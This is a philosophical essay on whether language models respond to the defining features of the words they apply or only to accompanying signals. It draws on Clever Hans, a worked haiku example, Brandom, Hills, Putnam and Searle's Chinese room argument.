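# Do Language Models Understand the Descriptions They Apply, or Only Get Them Right?

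## Correct answers and what they respond to

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions correctly without being able to do arithmetic. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. He also answered questions about written German, the calendar and musical notes, though he could not read, did not know the calendar and could not recognise the notes. He gave correct answers for months, in front of thousands of people. The case has become the standard example of a problem that also arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A system may answer a wide range of questions correctly without responding to anything that makes those answers correct.

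Nobody was cheating, as far as anyone could establish. Von Osten had spent four years teaching Hans roughly as a primary school teaches children, with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots for correct answers, and he believed in the result. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that ruled out deliberate signals and any familiar kind of accidental signal. The statement called for a serious investigation. It did not conclude that the horse could reason, though later retellings sometimes claim it did.

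Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments, which he describes in *Clever Hans* (1911). He began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, placed so that no person present could see the number, and asked him to tap it. Hans was right in 8 per cent of these 49 trials, and in 98 per cent of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the sums. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference.

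Hans was therefore getting something from the questioner, and Pfungst next varied whether the horse could see him, using large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner and 6 per cent of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Pfungst separately counted 11 trials in which he could not tell, because the horse had strained at his lines to see the man. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Hans had been right in 72 per cent of such doubtful trials. Von Osten had counted those as trials in which the horse saw nothing, so it looked as if Hans did not need to see the questioner.

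Hans took his cues from tiny movements by the questioner. He began to tap when the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward at the expected number. People, including Pfungst, made these movements without knowing it. Once Pfungst had noticed the upward jerk, he could also make it on purpose. In his most telling test, he asked for 3 plus 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort came out the same way. Hans was often off by one because the questioner's concentration had lapsed, but people had taken these errors for miscounting, like a child's.

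Machine learning researchers speak of a "Clever Hans effect". *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of speech recordings used in medicine, defines it as strong performance that comes from exploiting unintended features that correlate with the right label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Hans to an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. *Chimera* (2025) reports that some models that accept images answer partly from the wording of the question.

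The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between criteria and symptoms makes it easier to state what went wrong with Hans. He drew it in the Blue Book, a set of notes he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. Suppose medicine defines angina (here a disease of the throat, not the heart) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says she knows a patient has angina because she found the bacillus in his blood is giving what Wittgenstein calls a criterion. If she points to his inflamed throat instead, she is giving a symptom, something that experience has shown to accompany the criterion. Saying that a man with the bacillus has angina loosely restates the definition, whereas saying that a man has angina whenever his throat is inflamed is a hypothesis that might be false.

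The same distinction applies to other words. A description is a word or phrase that is true of some things and not of others, such as "haiku", "valid argument" or "has angina". To apply a description is to judge that it is true of a case. Its grounds are the facts about the case that make it true, and a defining feature is a feature that belongs to the grounds, as the bacillus does. A signal is a feature that usually accompanies the defining features but does not make the description true. The inflamed throat is a signal, and so was the jerk of von Osten's head. Reliable output is a high rate of correct answers over some range of cases, however the answers come about. Hans had reliable output, and his range was the questions whose answers a visible questioner knew. He got nearly all of those right.

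Wittgenstein warned that when people are asked which phenomenon is the criterion and which is the symptom, in most cases they can answer only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever settling the question, and he did not think this had to be a deplorable lack of clarity. But someone has to fix a definition before anyone can ask whether a system responds to grounds or to signals, and for many everyday words that definition will be partly a choice.

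### How a language model comes to give its answers

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. As Millière and Buckner set out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the basic training task is to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a whole word or part of one. Given "To be or not to", the network assigns a probability to each token that might follow, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in such predictions. The training text includes websites, books and computer code, and often runs to trillions of words. To write, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the step on the longer text.

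This first stage, known as pretraining, produces a network that is good at continuing a text but cannot reliably follow an instruction. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample exchanges with good replies and then on people's rankings of alternative replies, which shift the model towards what people prefer. Improvements in ability come increasingly from this second stage, called post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Many current models also accept images, and many can use other programs, such as a search engine or a tool that runs code.

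Now give such a model a pile of short poems and have it label each one "haiku" or "not haiku". English-speaking schools commonly teach that a haiku has three lines, of five, seven and five syllables, and for the sake of a clear example let that be the definition. The syllable counts are then defining features. Haiku also tend to contain a word that points to a season, such as "snow" or "cherry blossom", and under this definition the season word is only a signal. (In the Japanese tradition the season word belongs to the form, and many poets who write haiku in English ignore the syllable count. So the example needs a decision of just the kind Wittgenstein described.)

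A model could get most of the pile right in two quite different ways. It might in effect count syllables, which would take some doing, since tokens do not line up with syllables, though a model that can run code might hand the counting to a program. Or it might answer "haiku" whenever it meets a season word in three short lines. Compare two poems:

*The printer has jammed / and someone from accounting / has taken the key.*

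*Cherry blossoms fall / on the quiet temple steps / and drift slowly away.*

The printer poem meets the definition of a haiku but doesn't sound much like one. The blossom poem sounds exactly like a haiku, but its last line has one syllable too many. A model that counts syllables will accept only the printer poem, and a model that relies on the season word will accept only the blossom poem. The two models could still score almost the same on an ordinary set of poems, where nearly every three-line poem about blossoms also has the right syllable count.

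Training reduces a model's prediction error, and any feature of the text that helps to reduce it will do, whether or not that feature is part of a definition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a model becomes sensitive to patterns in its input that correlate with certain continuations. If the word "haiku" tends to appear near poems that mention blossoms, then blossoms are such a pattern, as is a syllable count of five, seven and five, and training does not by itself favour the count.

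Hans's education had the same structure. In Pfungst's reconstruction, the horse faced a confusion of pins, balls and spoken number words, and the only constant was the movement of von Osten's body at the right tap. Because that movement coincided with the correct number of taps, Hans earned a carrot for stopping when von Osten's head moved, just as he would have for stopping at seven because seven was the sum.

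Sometimes the training material includes cases where the signal appears without the defining feature, or the reverse. Training then favors whichever is the better predictor. Often that should be the defining feature, since a model that relies on blossoms will make errors if it meets enough haiku about printers. But in pretraining, the model learns to predict what people wrote, which is not always true. If people regularly call poems like the blossom poem haiku without counting syllables, blossoms may predict the word "haiku" better than the syllable count does. Post-training has a similar weakness, because a rater who does not count syllables will prefer whatever looks right. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) draws the lesson directly from Hans that a system may learn only the cue that earns the reward, rather than what its trainers think they are teaching.

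It doesn't follow that models must rely on signals. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring, from the fact that developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. This inference ignores post-training and mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of how it now works. A model could, for example, predict the word "haiku" by counting syllables. Beckmann and Queloz likewise hold that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. Models also learn complex features that are of no immediate use in predicting the next token, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation of why.

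### The question

The training task therefore leaves the question open, so we have to examine the trained model, one description at a time. When a language model applies a description correctly, does its answer depend on the defining features? If so, the answer would change if those features changed and stay the same if only the signals did. The result may vary within a single model. A model could respond to the defining features of "haiku" but not to those of "valid argument", or count syllables in some poems and rely on mentions of blossoms in others. Beckmann and Queloz argue that crude and sophisticated methods do coexist in the same model.

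A test score alone does not settle the question either way. Millière and Buckner borrow from cognitive science the distinction between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which is the ability the task is meant to reveal. A model can answer correctly without having the ability, as Hans did, and it can answer incorrectly for reasons that have little to do with the ability. For example, a model that can count syllables may still get "fire" wrong, because some speakers pronounce it with one syllable and others with two.

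Whether the model is conscious is a separate matter. Hans presumably felt hunger and pleasure, and Pfungst thought only the desire for food moved the horse to act, yet Hans did not respond to number. A pocket calculator's answer changes with the digits entered, though hardly anyone supposes that it feels anything.

Usefulness is also a separate matter. A doctor in a town where almost every inflamed throat comes from the bacillus can treat her patients well by looking down their throats. An editor who wants a rough sorting of a thousand poems may be content with a model that sorts them by whether they mention blossoms. How much it matters that a model relies on a signal instead of the defining feature depends on how often one occurs without the other, and that depends on the cases that turn up as much as on the model. Von Osten's visitors could have watched for years without seeing such a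 case, because the person questioning Hans nearly always knew the answer.

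## What responding to the grounds of a description requires

A thermometer's reading, unlike Clever Hans's answers, depends on the thing it reports. The liquid expands when the air warms, whether or not anyone nearby knows the temperature. Yet hardly anyone would say that a thermometer knows what "warm" means. A person who calls a room warm can also conclude that the heating is on, or take the remark back on discovering that she has a fever. Philosophers disagree about which of these further abilities matter. Two people may agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it responds to the grounds of a description, only because one requires more than the other. So it helps to add the requirements one at a time, starting from almost nothing.

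### Reliable response and dependence

The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, points out that even simple things can respond reliably to differences in their surroundings. A chunk of iron sorts environments into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees also sorts what it responds to, as does a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees red things. In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom supposes that the parrot says this in exactly the circumstances in which a human observer would, so the two would score the same on any test of accuracy.

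Both essays build on the work of the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars (1956) rejected the idea that someone has the concept of green just because they respond to green objects in standard conditions with the words "This is green".

Output can be reliable without any contact with the thing described. Suppose a street display shows the typical temperature for the date and hour, taken from a stored table. In a mild climate it would be close to right on most days. But if a freak frost arrived in June, the display would still show 18 degrees while a thermometer beside it dropped to zero. The thermometer's reading depends on the defining feature, which is the temperature. It changes when the temperature changes, but not when only the usual accompaniments, the date and hour, change. The parrot's squawk probably depends on the defining feature too,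 provided the colour sets it off and not, say, the trainer's face.

### Equal accuracy, different sensitivity

Many systems will fall somewhere between the thermometer and the street display, and a small calculation shows how an ordinary test can miss the difference. In the haiku example, with its classroom definition, G (for grounds) is the 5-7-5 form and S (for signal) is the season word. A poem can have both, only G, only S, or neither. Suppose a researcher collects many poems of each of these four kinds and records how often a model answers "haiku". The rates below are invented.

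| | Season word (S) | No season word |
|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 form (G) | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Some other form | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The poem about the jammed printer belongs in the top right cell and the poem about cherry blossoms in the bottom left. Poems in these two cells are contrast cases, which have either the signal or the defining feature but not both.

We measure the effect of G by changing the syllable pattern while holding the season word fixed. Among poems with a season word, the rate rises from 0.40 to 0.98, a difference of 0.58. Among poems without one, it rises from 0.05 to 0.70, a difference of 0.65. These differences average 0.615. We measure the effect of S by changing the season word while holding the syllable pattern fixed. The differences are 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28 and 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, which average 0.315. So the model responds to both, but about twice as strongly to the syllable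 pattern as to the season word.

Now give the same model 1,000 ordinary poems, half of them haiku, and let the season word agree with the form in 95 per cent of each half. Then 475 haiku have a season word and 25 lack one, while 475 of the other poems lack a season word and 25 have one. For a poem that is not a haiku, the model is right when it does not say "haiku", so its rates of correct answers there are 0.95 without a season word and 0.60 with one. The expected number of correct answers is

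475 × 0.98 + 25 × 0.70 + 475 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.60 = 465.5 + 17.5 + 451.25 + 15 = 949.25,

or about 94.9 per cent. A cruder model that answers "haiku" whenever it meets a season word, and never otherwise, gets the 475 and the 475 right and all 50 contrast cases wrong. That makes 950, or 95 per cent. The test would put the model that never counts a syllable very slightly ahead.

A third model might count syllables every time, ignore the seasons, and miscount one poem in twenty, so it too would score 95 per cent.

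| Model | Effect of G | Effect of S | Correct on ordinary poems | Correct on contrast cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.615 | 0.315 | 94.9% | 65% |
| Season word only | 0 | 1 | 95% | 0% |
| Careless counter | 0.90 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

Only 50 of the 1,000 ordinary poems are contrast cases, so a model's behaviour on them can change its score by at most five points. Small errors on the other poems can easily hide a difference of that size. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make the same point in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* with the example of a doctor who consults a model that scores 95 per cent on a test of medical diagnosis. She cannot tell from that score whether the model relies on shortcuts, and she turned to it because her patient's case is unusual. Nor can she find out by checking how the model did on similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends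 on the causes of the disease, and she is still trying to identify those.

An average effect of 0.615 could come from a model that counts syllables a little unreliably in every poem, or from one that counts perfectly when the words are short and relies on the season word when they are long. Using a signal such as the season word can also be reasonable. A judge who misses a syllable because a poem is read aloud in a noisy room should give the season word some weight, given how often it goes with the form. This justification doesn't apply to the mixed model, which has the whole poem and still accepts 40 per cent of the poems that have a season word and the wrong form.

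### Using the description in inference

The careless counter and the parrot both respond to the right thing, but on Brandom's account the parrot does not grasp what its remark implies or rules out. It does not treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as a reason to conclude that the thing has a colour. The noise means nothing to the bird, though people can draw conclusions from it as they do from an instrument reading.

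Brandom takes from Sellars the view that grasping a concept means being able to tell in practice what follows from applying it and what it follows from. These inferences need not be formal logic. Someone who knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and anyone who could not do so would hardly have the concepts of east and west. It follows that nobody can have just one concept. On this view, a creature that could label red things but do nothing else with the label would no more grasp the concept of red than a parrot trained to say "red" does.

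If the printer poem is a haiku, it has seventeen syllables and is not a sonnet. If the thief took "the master key" instead of "the key", the last line would have seven syllables and the poem would no longer be a haiku. A model that accepts the poem as a haiku but cannot make any of these inferences has little more than the label.

Philosophers dispute whether inference gives a word its meaning. Fodor and Lepore, in *Brandom Beleaguered*, contrast Brandom's order of explanation with a "bottom-up" one, which starts from what a word refers to and then builds up to the content of whole sentences. On that kind of account, the word "red" might refer to red things before anyone reasons with it. But both sides can agree that competent speakers, unlike parrots, reason with the words they apply.

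Language models are least like parrots here, since they can produce any number of sentences about what follows from what. But the worry about signals applies to these sentences too. "Scarlet is a shade of red" is a common sentence, and a model could complete it as a familiar phrase, much as it could label a poem by its mention of blossoms. Inferences that nobody is likely to have written down, such as the one about the master key, are better evidence.

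### Citing the grounds and taking a judgement back

Sellars tells a story about John, a young necktie seller who learned his colour words in daylight and uses them reliably. In Brandom's retelling, the shop installs electric lighting, and John finds that some of the ties he calls green indoors are blue when he takes them outside. He still feels inclined to say "green" under the lamps, but he now knows that he can't reliably judge colours there, so he says only that the tie *looks* green.

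To do this, John needs good eyes and other ways of finding out that a tie is blue, such as carrying it to the street or asking a colleague. He also has to believe that ties do not change colour when they are taken outside. A parrot under the same lamps would go on saying "green". A thermometer hanging in direct sun reads too high and has no way to correct for the sunshine.

A comparable test for a model would challenge its verdicts. If it has called the blossom poem a haiku and a user objects that the last line has six syllables, the model should check the count and withdraw the label. If it has called the printer poem a haiku and the user objects that the poem mentions no season, it should keep the label, because the objection is irrelevant under the classroom definition. A model that withdraws the label both times is responding to the fact that someone objected, which is one more signal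 of error because people usually object when something is wrong.

Citing the grounds for a description is a separate ability from withdrawing the description, and is easier to imitate. A program could print "because it has five, seven and five syllables" after every poem it accepts as a haiku, however it decided. Whether the reasons models give match the process behind their answers is an empirical question with its own literature.

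### Treating the grounds as reasons

Suppose a magazine hires a clerk to sort submissions and gives him a card that reads "5-7-5: pile H". He counts syllables accurately. When someone asks why a poem is in pile H, he points to the count, and if a recount shows that a line has one syllable too many, he moves the poem. But for all he knows, pile H is for poems that fit a narrow column. His sorting depends on the defining feature of "haiku", he can cite that feature, and he corrects his mistakes, yet he has not judged any poem to be a haiku.

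Brandom finds two requirements in Sellars that the clerk does not meet. When an observer says "That's red", she endorses a claim, which means she commits herself to its truth and may have to defend it. Her claim can also support other claims and be supported by them. The clerk endorses nothing about the poems and does not treat the syllable count as a reason for thinking something true.

Giving him one more belief, that a count of five, seven and five is a reason to call a poem a haiku, would not be enough. Lewis Carroll showed why in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if those premises are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts that too and still declines, and this could go on forever. Brandom thinks the puzzle results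 from treating every good inference as a hidden belief of the form "if this, then that". At some point a thinker has to treat one thing as a reason for another, rather than only believe that it is one. Brandom's *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* describes being rational as telling "in practice what is a reason for what".

This makes the requirement less mysterious, because people show what they treat as a reason by what they infer, defend and retract. It does not settle whether a model can undertake a commitment at all, which depends on more than its skill with words.

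Conscious experience would not be enough either. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a conscious person deliberately copying Egyptian hieroglyphs. An Egyptologist can read the copy, but the signs mean nothing to the person who drew them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt argued that a feeling of having understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding.

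### Understanding why

One influential account of understanding brings several of these abilities together. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), asks what it takes to understand why something is the case, as opposed to merely knowing why. Her answer is that the person who understands has the relationship between a fact and its explanation under her "cognitive control". She must correctly believe the fact and its explanation, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to do six things. With the fact that the printer poem is a haiku, and its syllable pattern as the explanation, they come out like this:

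- follow someone else's explanation of why the printer poem is a haiku;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that the poem is a haiku from the information that its lines have five, seven and five syllables;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar but different case, for example that a new poem with a six-syllable last line is not a haiku;
- give the syllable pattern as the explanation when told that the printer poem is a haiku;
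- give the right explanation in the similar case, where the extra syllable is what disqualifies the poem.

A child whose teacher tells her "that one's a haiku because of its syllables" may know why it is a haiku and still be unable to do most of what Hills lists. The two items about similar cases are especially important, because someone who has memorised one poem and one explanation will fail them. They also connect Hills's account to dependence, since a child who can handle a new poem can say what would happen if the defining feature were different. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made a similar point more generally. He held that explaining something means showing its actual connections with other things, while understanding it means seeing what those connections would be in situations that have not come about.

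Emily Sullivan objects that the abilities on Hills's list are not special to understanding, because a person already needs them to know a proposition. Morita (2024) discusses this objection and thinks that Sullivan has confused the issue. The dispute matters less for language models than in the theory of knowledge, because an examiner can test for each of the six abilities without deciding what to call them.

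Hills's account is only one of several. Queloz and Beckmann place it beside theories that treat understanding as grasping causes, grasping how many facts hang together, or compressing many cases under one rule. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis might reasonably ask about any of these. Hills's list omits John's ability to see that the lamps are misleading him, so someone could satisfy all six items in good conditions without being able to tell when conditions are bad.

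### Words that fit the scheme badly

So far the haiku has made things easy, because it came with a definition. Wittgenstein's best-known example of a word without one is "game". In the *Philosophical Investigations* he told his readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games and see whether anything is common to them all. He found overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family, and no single shared feature. Some games have winners and some do not, and patience has only one player. (Bernard Suits later proposed a definition anyway, on which playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Philosophers still argue about whether it works.)

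Even if no single feature is common to all games, some features help to make an activity a game, while others only signal that it is one. Rules, competition and play all help to make an activity a game, though none of them is essential. A cardboard box with bright lettering does not, though many games come in one. Two children on a train who take turns spotting red cars are playing a game without any equipment, and a first-aid kit in a bright cardboard box is not a game. A model that gets both cases right is relying on something better than the box.

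The calculation becomes messier because there is no single G to switch on and off. A tester has to vary rules, competition and play separately and measure the effect of each. In borderline cases, such as a child bouncing a ball against a wall, competent speakers disagree, so the tester has no correct answer to mark the model against.

The word "gold" raises a different difficulty. It has a good definition, the element with 79 protons, but few people who buy rings can check for this. They go by colour, weight and the hallmark. Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that people can use such a word because of a "division of linguistic labour", in which most speakers rely on a few experts who can tell gold from things that look like it. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he did not conclude that the two words meant the same to him.

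The ring buyer does badly by the standard of the crossed design, because she calls well-made brass gold. But if an assayer tells her that it is brass, she withdraws the claim, which she would not do on the word of a passer-by. So her considered judgement depends on the defining feature, through the assayer's test, even though her first impression does not.

Putnam asks us to imagine that in about 1750, when nobody knew the chemical composition of water, the lakes of a distant planet contained a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition. In his view, the word "water", as people on Earth used it then, was already false of that liquid. If he is right, everyone in 1750 applied the word by its signals, and there was no expert to correct them.

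Chick sexers seem to be in the reverse of the clerk's position, since they know what "male" means but supposedly cannot say how they recognise it. Hatcheries employ them to sort day-old chicks, which look almost identical, and experienced sexers handle about a thousand an hour with very few mistakes. Philosophers often exaggerate by saying that sexers have no idea how they do it. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) gave beginners brief written instructions on where to look and what shape to look for, and the beginners then did about as well on photographs as a sample of experts. Still, a sexer who learned by practice and could not describe the shape would be no less reliable. She would also know what follows from a chick's being male, and she would accept correction if a chick she had sorted as male later laid an egg. The small bump she responds to is, strictly speaking, a signal,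 since it usually goes with being male but does not make a chick male.

The requirements therefore do not form a sequence in which meeting the last guarantees meeting all the earlier ones. The clerk sorts by the defining feature of "haiku" but can draw no conclusions about haiku. The sexer and the ring buyer draw plenty of conclusions about cockerels and gold but identify them by signals.

### Odd numbers

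Even when people know a description's exact definition, their judgments can depend on how good an example something seems. Psychologists had found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others, such as an apple being a better fruit than an olive, and many took this as a sign that such categories have no strict definition. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Lee Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate examples of "odd number" on the same kind of scale, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. The number 3 received an average rating of 1.6 and 447 a rating of 3.7. People gave graded ratings even after agreeing that membership was all or nothing, and they confirmed that good examples belonged more quickly than they did for poor ones.

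So a graded response does not show that a definition is missing, or that the person responding does not know it. The same caution should apply to a model that is quicker or more confident with 3 than with 447. But rating 447 a poor example of an odd number is very different from denying that it is odd. The mixed model in the haiku example makes the second, more serious kind of mistake, because its verdicts shift with the season word and some of them are therefore wrong.

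People make that kind of mistake too. In *The Difficulties of Executing Simple Algorithms* (2013), Gary Lupyan found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, apparently because two of its three digits are odd. Some made this mistake even though they could correctly state the rule for odd and even numbers and had unlimited time to answer.

### A weak requirement and a strong one

If responding to grounds means picking out the defining features, citing them and treating them as reasons, most people fail for most of the words they use. The ring buyer fails for "gold" and some chick sexers fail for "male". If Putnam is right, everybody in 1750 failed for "water". A standard that excludes nearly everyone seems a poor test of what sets people apart from machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related contrast. Plato and Aristotle reserved the Greek word *episteme*, which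 some scholars translate as "understanding", for an exceptional achievement, whereas people today readily say that someone understands why a coffee cup spilled.

The objection works against anyone who demands a full performance on every occasion, but a defender of the demanding readings can ask for less. Brandom requires mastery of at least *some* of a concept's inferential relations, and he asks that a claim be open to challenge, even if nobody ever challenges it. The ring buyer meets this standard because she knows that an assay would settle the matter and her own eyes would not, and she can act on that. The chick sexer knows that a bird that lays an egg is female. It is harder to show that speakers in 1750 met the standard, though they could at least have treated a difference between two samples as a reason to doubt that both were water.

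Queloz and Beckmann offer a different reply. They concede that human minds also run several processes at once, some of them crude. But they argue that a person who can explain something can usually also predict it and say what would happen if it were different, so doing one of these well is fair evidence of being able to do the others. They deny that this inference is safe with current language models, where a correct answer may come from a mixture of sound and unsound processes. Their claim about people is plausible, but only as a rule of thumb, since Lupyan's subjects could state the rule for even numbers and some of them still got 798 wrong.

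Distinguishing two requirements, then, is better than arguing over one word. The weak requirement is that the answer depends on the grounds. The strong requirement is that whoever gives the answer also recognises the defining features as reasons for it, and so can defend the answer or give it up on the basis of those reasons. A thermometer can meet the weak requirement, but nobody supposes that it meets the strong one. As the mixed model shows, a system can meet the weak requirement to different degrees, so anyone who says that a system meets it should say how well and over what range of cases.

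Much of the debate about language models goes wrong when people use evidence about one requirement to argue about the other. An editor who wants poems sorted by the classroom definition, including the odd ones about printers, needs a model that meets the weak requirement for the poems she is likely to receive. The doctor needs the same for her patients. Queloz and Beckmann base their conception of machine understanding on this kind of need. They look for internal processes that mirror the structure of the subject matter, operate when they should, and control the model's output. This standard is stricter than requiring only that the answers depend on the grounds, because it also concerns how the model produces those answers. It does not require the model to recognise anything as a reason.

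Sceptics differ in the same way. Those who say that language models only match superficial patterns deny that the models meet the weak requirement. That is a factual claim about particular models and descriptions, and contrast cases can provide evidence for or against it. Krzanowski's scepticism depends on the strong requirement. He says that understanding involves "commitment to content, sensitivity to error, and responsiveness to reasons", and that a system that understands is answerable to how things are. He does not deny that models have sophisticated internal representations. If a researcher showed that a model counts the syllables in every poem and ignores the blossoms, the claim about superficial patterns would be false for that model and the word "haiku". Krzanowski could accept this result and still say that the model is in the position of the clerk.

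Brandom's own view falls between the two and would need different evidence from either. Dependence alone is not enough for him, since the parrot may have it. He requires a speaker to be able to use a description as a premise and a conclusion, and to have the standing to make a claim and answer for it. Tests of inference give direct evidence of that ability but much less direct evidence of the standing, because a speaker has standing partly through what other people hold her to.

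## The Chinese room and the lookup table

The magazine clerk who sorts poems by their syllables does his job perfectly without knowing that he is judging haiku. The philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined himself in much the same position in *Minds, brains, and programs*, to argue that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program, however good its answers are.

Searle had in mind some programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. The programs could draw the same kind of conclusion because they stored a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the programs literally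 understood the stories, a view he called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules told him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, going by their shapes alone. The people outside called the batches a script, a story and questions, and they called the symbols he handed back answers, but he knew none of this. Suppose the rules became so good that his answers read exactly like a native speaker's, and suppose he was also given stories and questions in English, which he answered in the usual way. The people outside would find both sets of answers equally good, even though he would know that the English story was about a hamburger and have no idea that the Chinese symbols told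 a story.

When Searle answers in Chinese, he does what the computer does, so he has whatever the computer has by virtue of its program. He doesn't understand the story, so running the program can't be enough for understanding it. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he says he understands no Chinese at all, even with the rule book.

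### Form and content

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out in three premises:

1. Computer programs are formal.
2. Human minds have contents.
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.

He concludes that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

A program is formal because its rules identify symbols by their shape or position, not by their meaning. A rule might tell a machine to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. Contents are what thoughts are about. Someone thinking about the last election may have words running through her head, but they are about the election only because she attaches meanings to them. If running a program were enough for having a mind, by the second premise it would also be enough for having contents, which contradicts the third premise.

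So the argument depends mostly on the third premise. The room supports it, and so does a variation in which Searle gets bored and treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the shapes of the symbols makes one reading right and the others wrong.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that Searle was assuming what he needed to prove. They compared him to someone who argues that light can't be electromagnetic because shaking a magnet in a dark room produces no visible light. Physicists later showed that light is electromagnetic, and perhaps later research will show that content is just form of the right kind. Searle replied that electromagnetic radiation has physical powers for physicists to investigate, whereas formal symbols have none except the power to bring about the next step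 when the program runs.

That reply works against a program considered apart from any machine that runs it. Searle agrees that an actual computer has physical powers, such as giving off heat, but he says these can't help strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter. He also says he has not tried to prove that computers can't think, or that only brains can. His conclusion is therefore narrower than its reputation, since it concerns only whether a program by itself is enough for thinking.

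Language models are neural networks, unlike Schank's programs, whose rules people wrote by hand. But Searle had already considered such networks. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who know no Chinese, each doing the work of one small part of the network. One man with a rule book could also carry out the same calculation step by step. So if the argument works against Schank's programs, it works against language models too.

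People still use the Chinese room argument that way. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes a dispute among people who think language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Some of them infer that the models are intelligent, while others deny it, along the lines of the Chinese room argument. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that language models have fatally undermined the argument. Better answers alone could not undermine it, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect.

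### Three replies and where they stand

According to the "systems reply", the man understands no Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

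Some defenders say that he would then have two subsystems in his head, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

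His answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no process inside him does either. That is far from obvious. A person's visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in his two eyes, even if he knows no geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong, even if they all thought only in Chinese.

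The memorised rule book does not refute the claim that the system understands Chinese, but this does not show that the claim is true. Its defenders need a reason besides the quality of the answers, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

The "robot reply" puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that this gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. This argument depends on his answer to the systems reply, because defenders of the robot reply say that the robot understands, not the man inside it. The robot reply also raises the symbol grounding problem of how symbols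 come to stand for things in the world.

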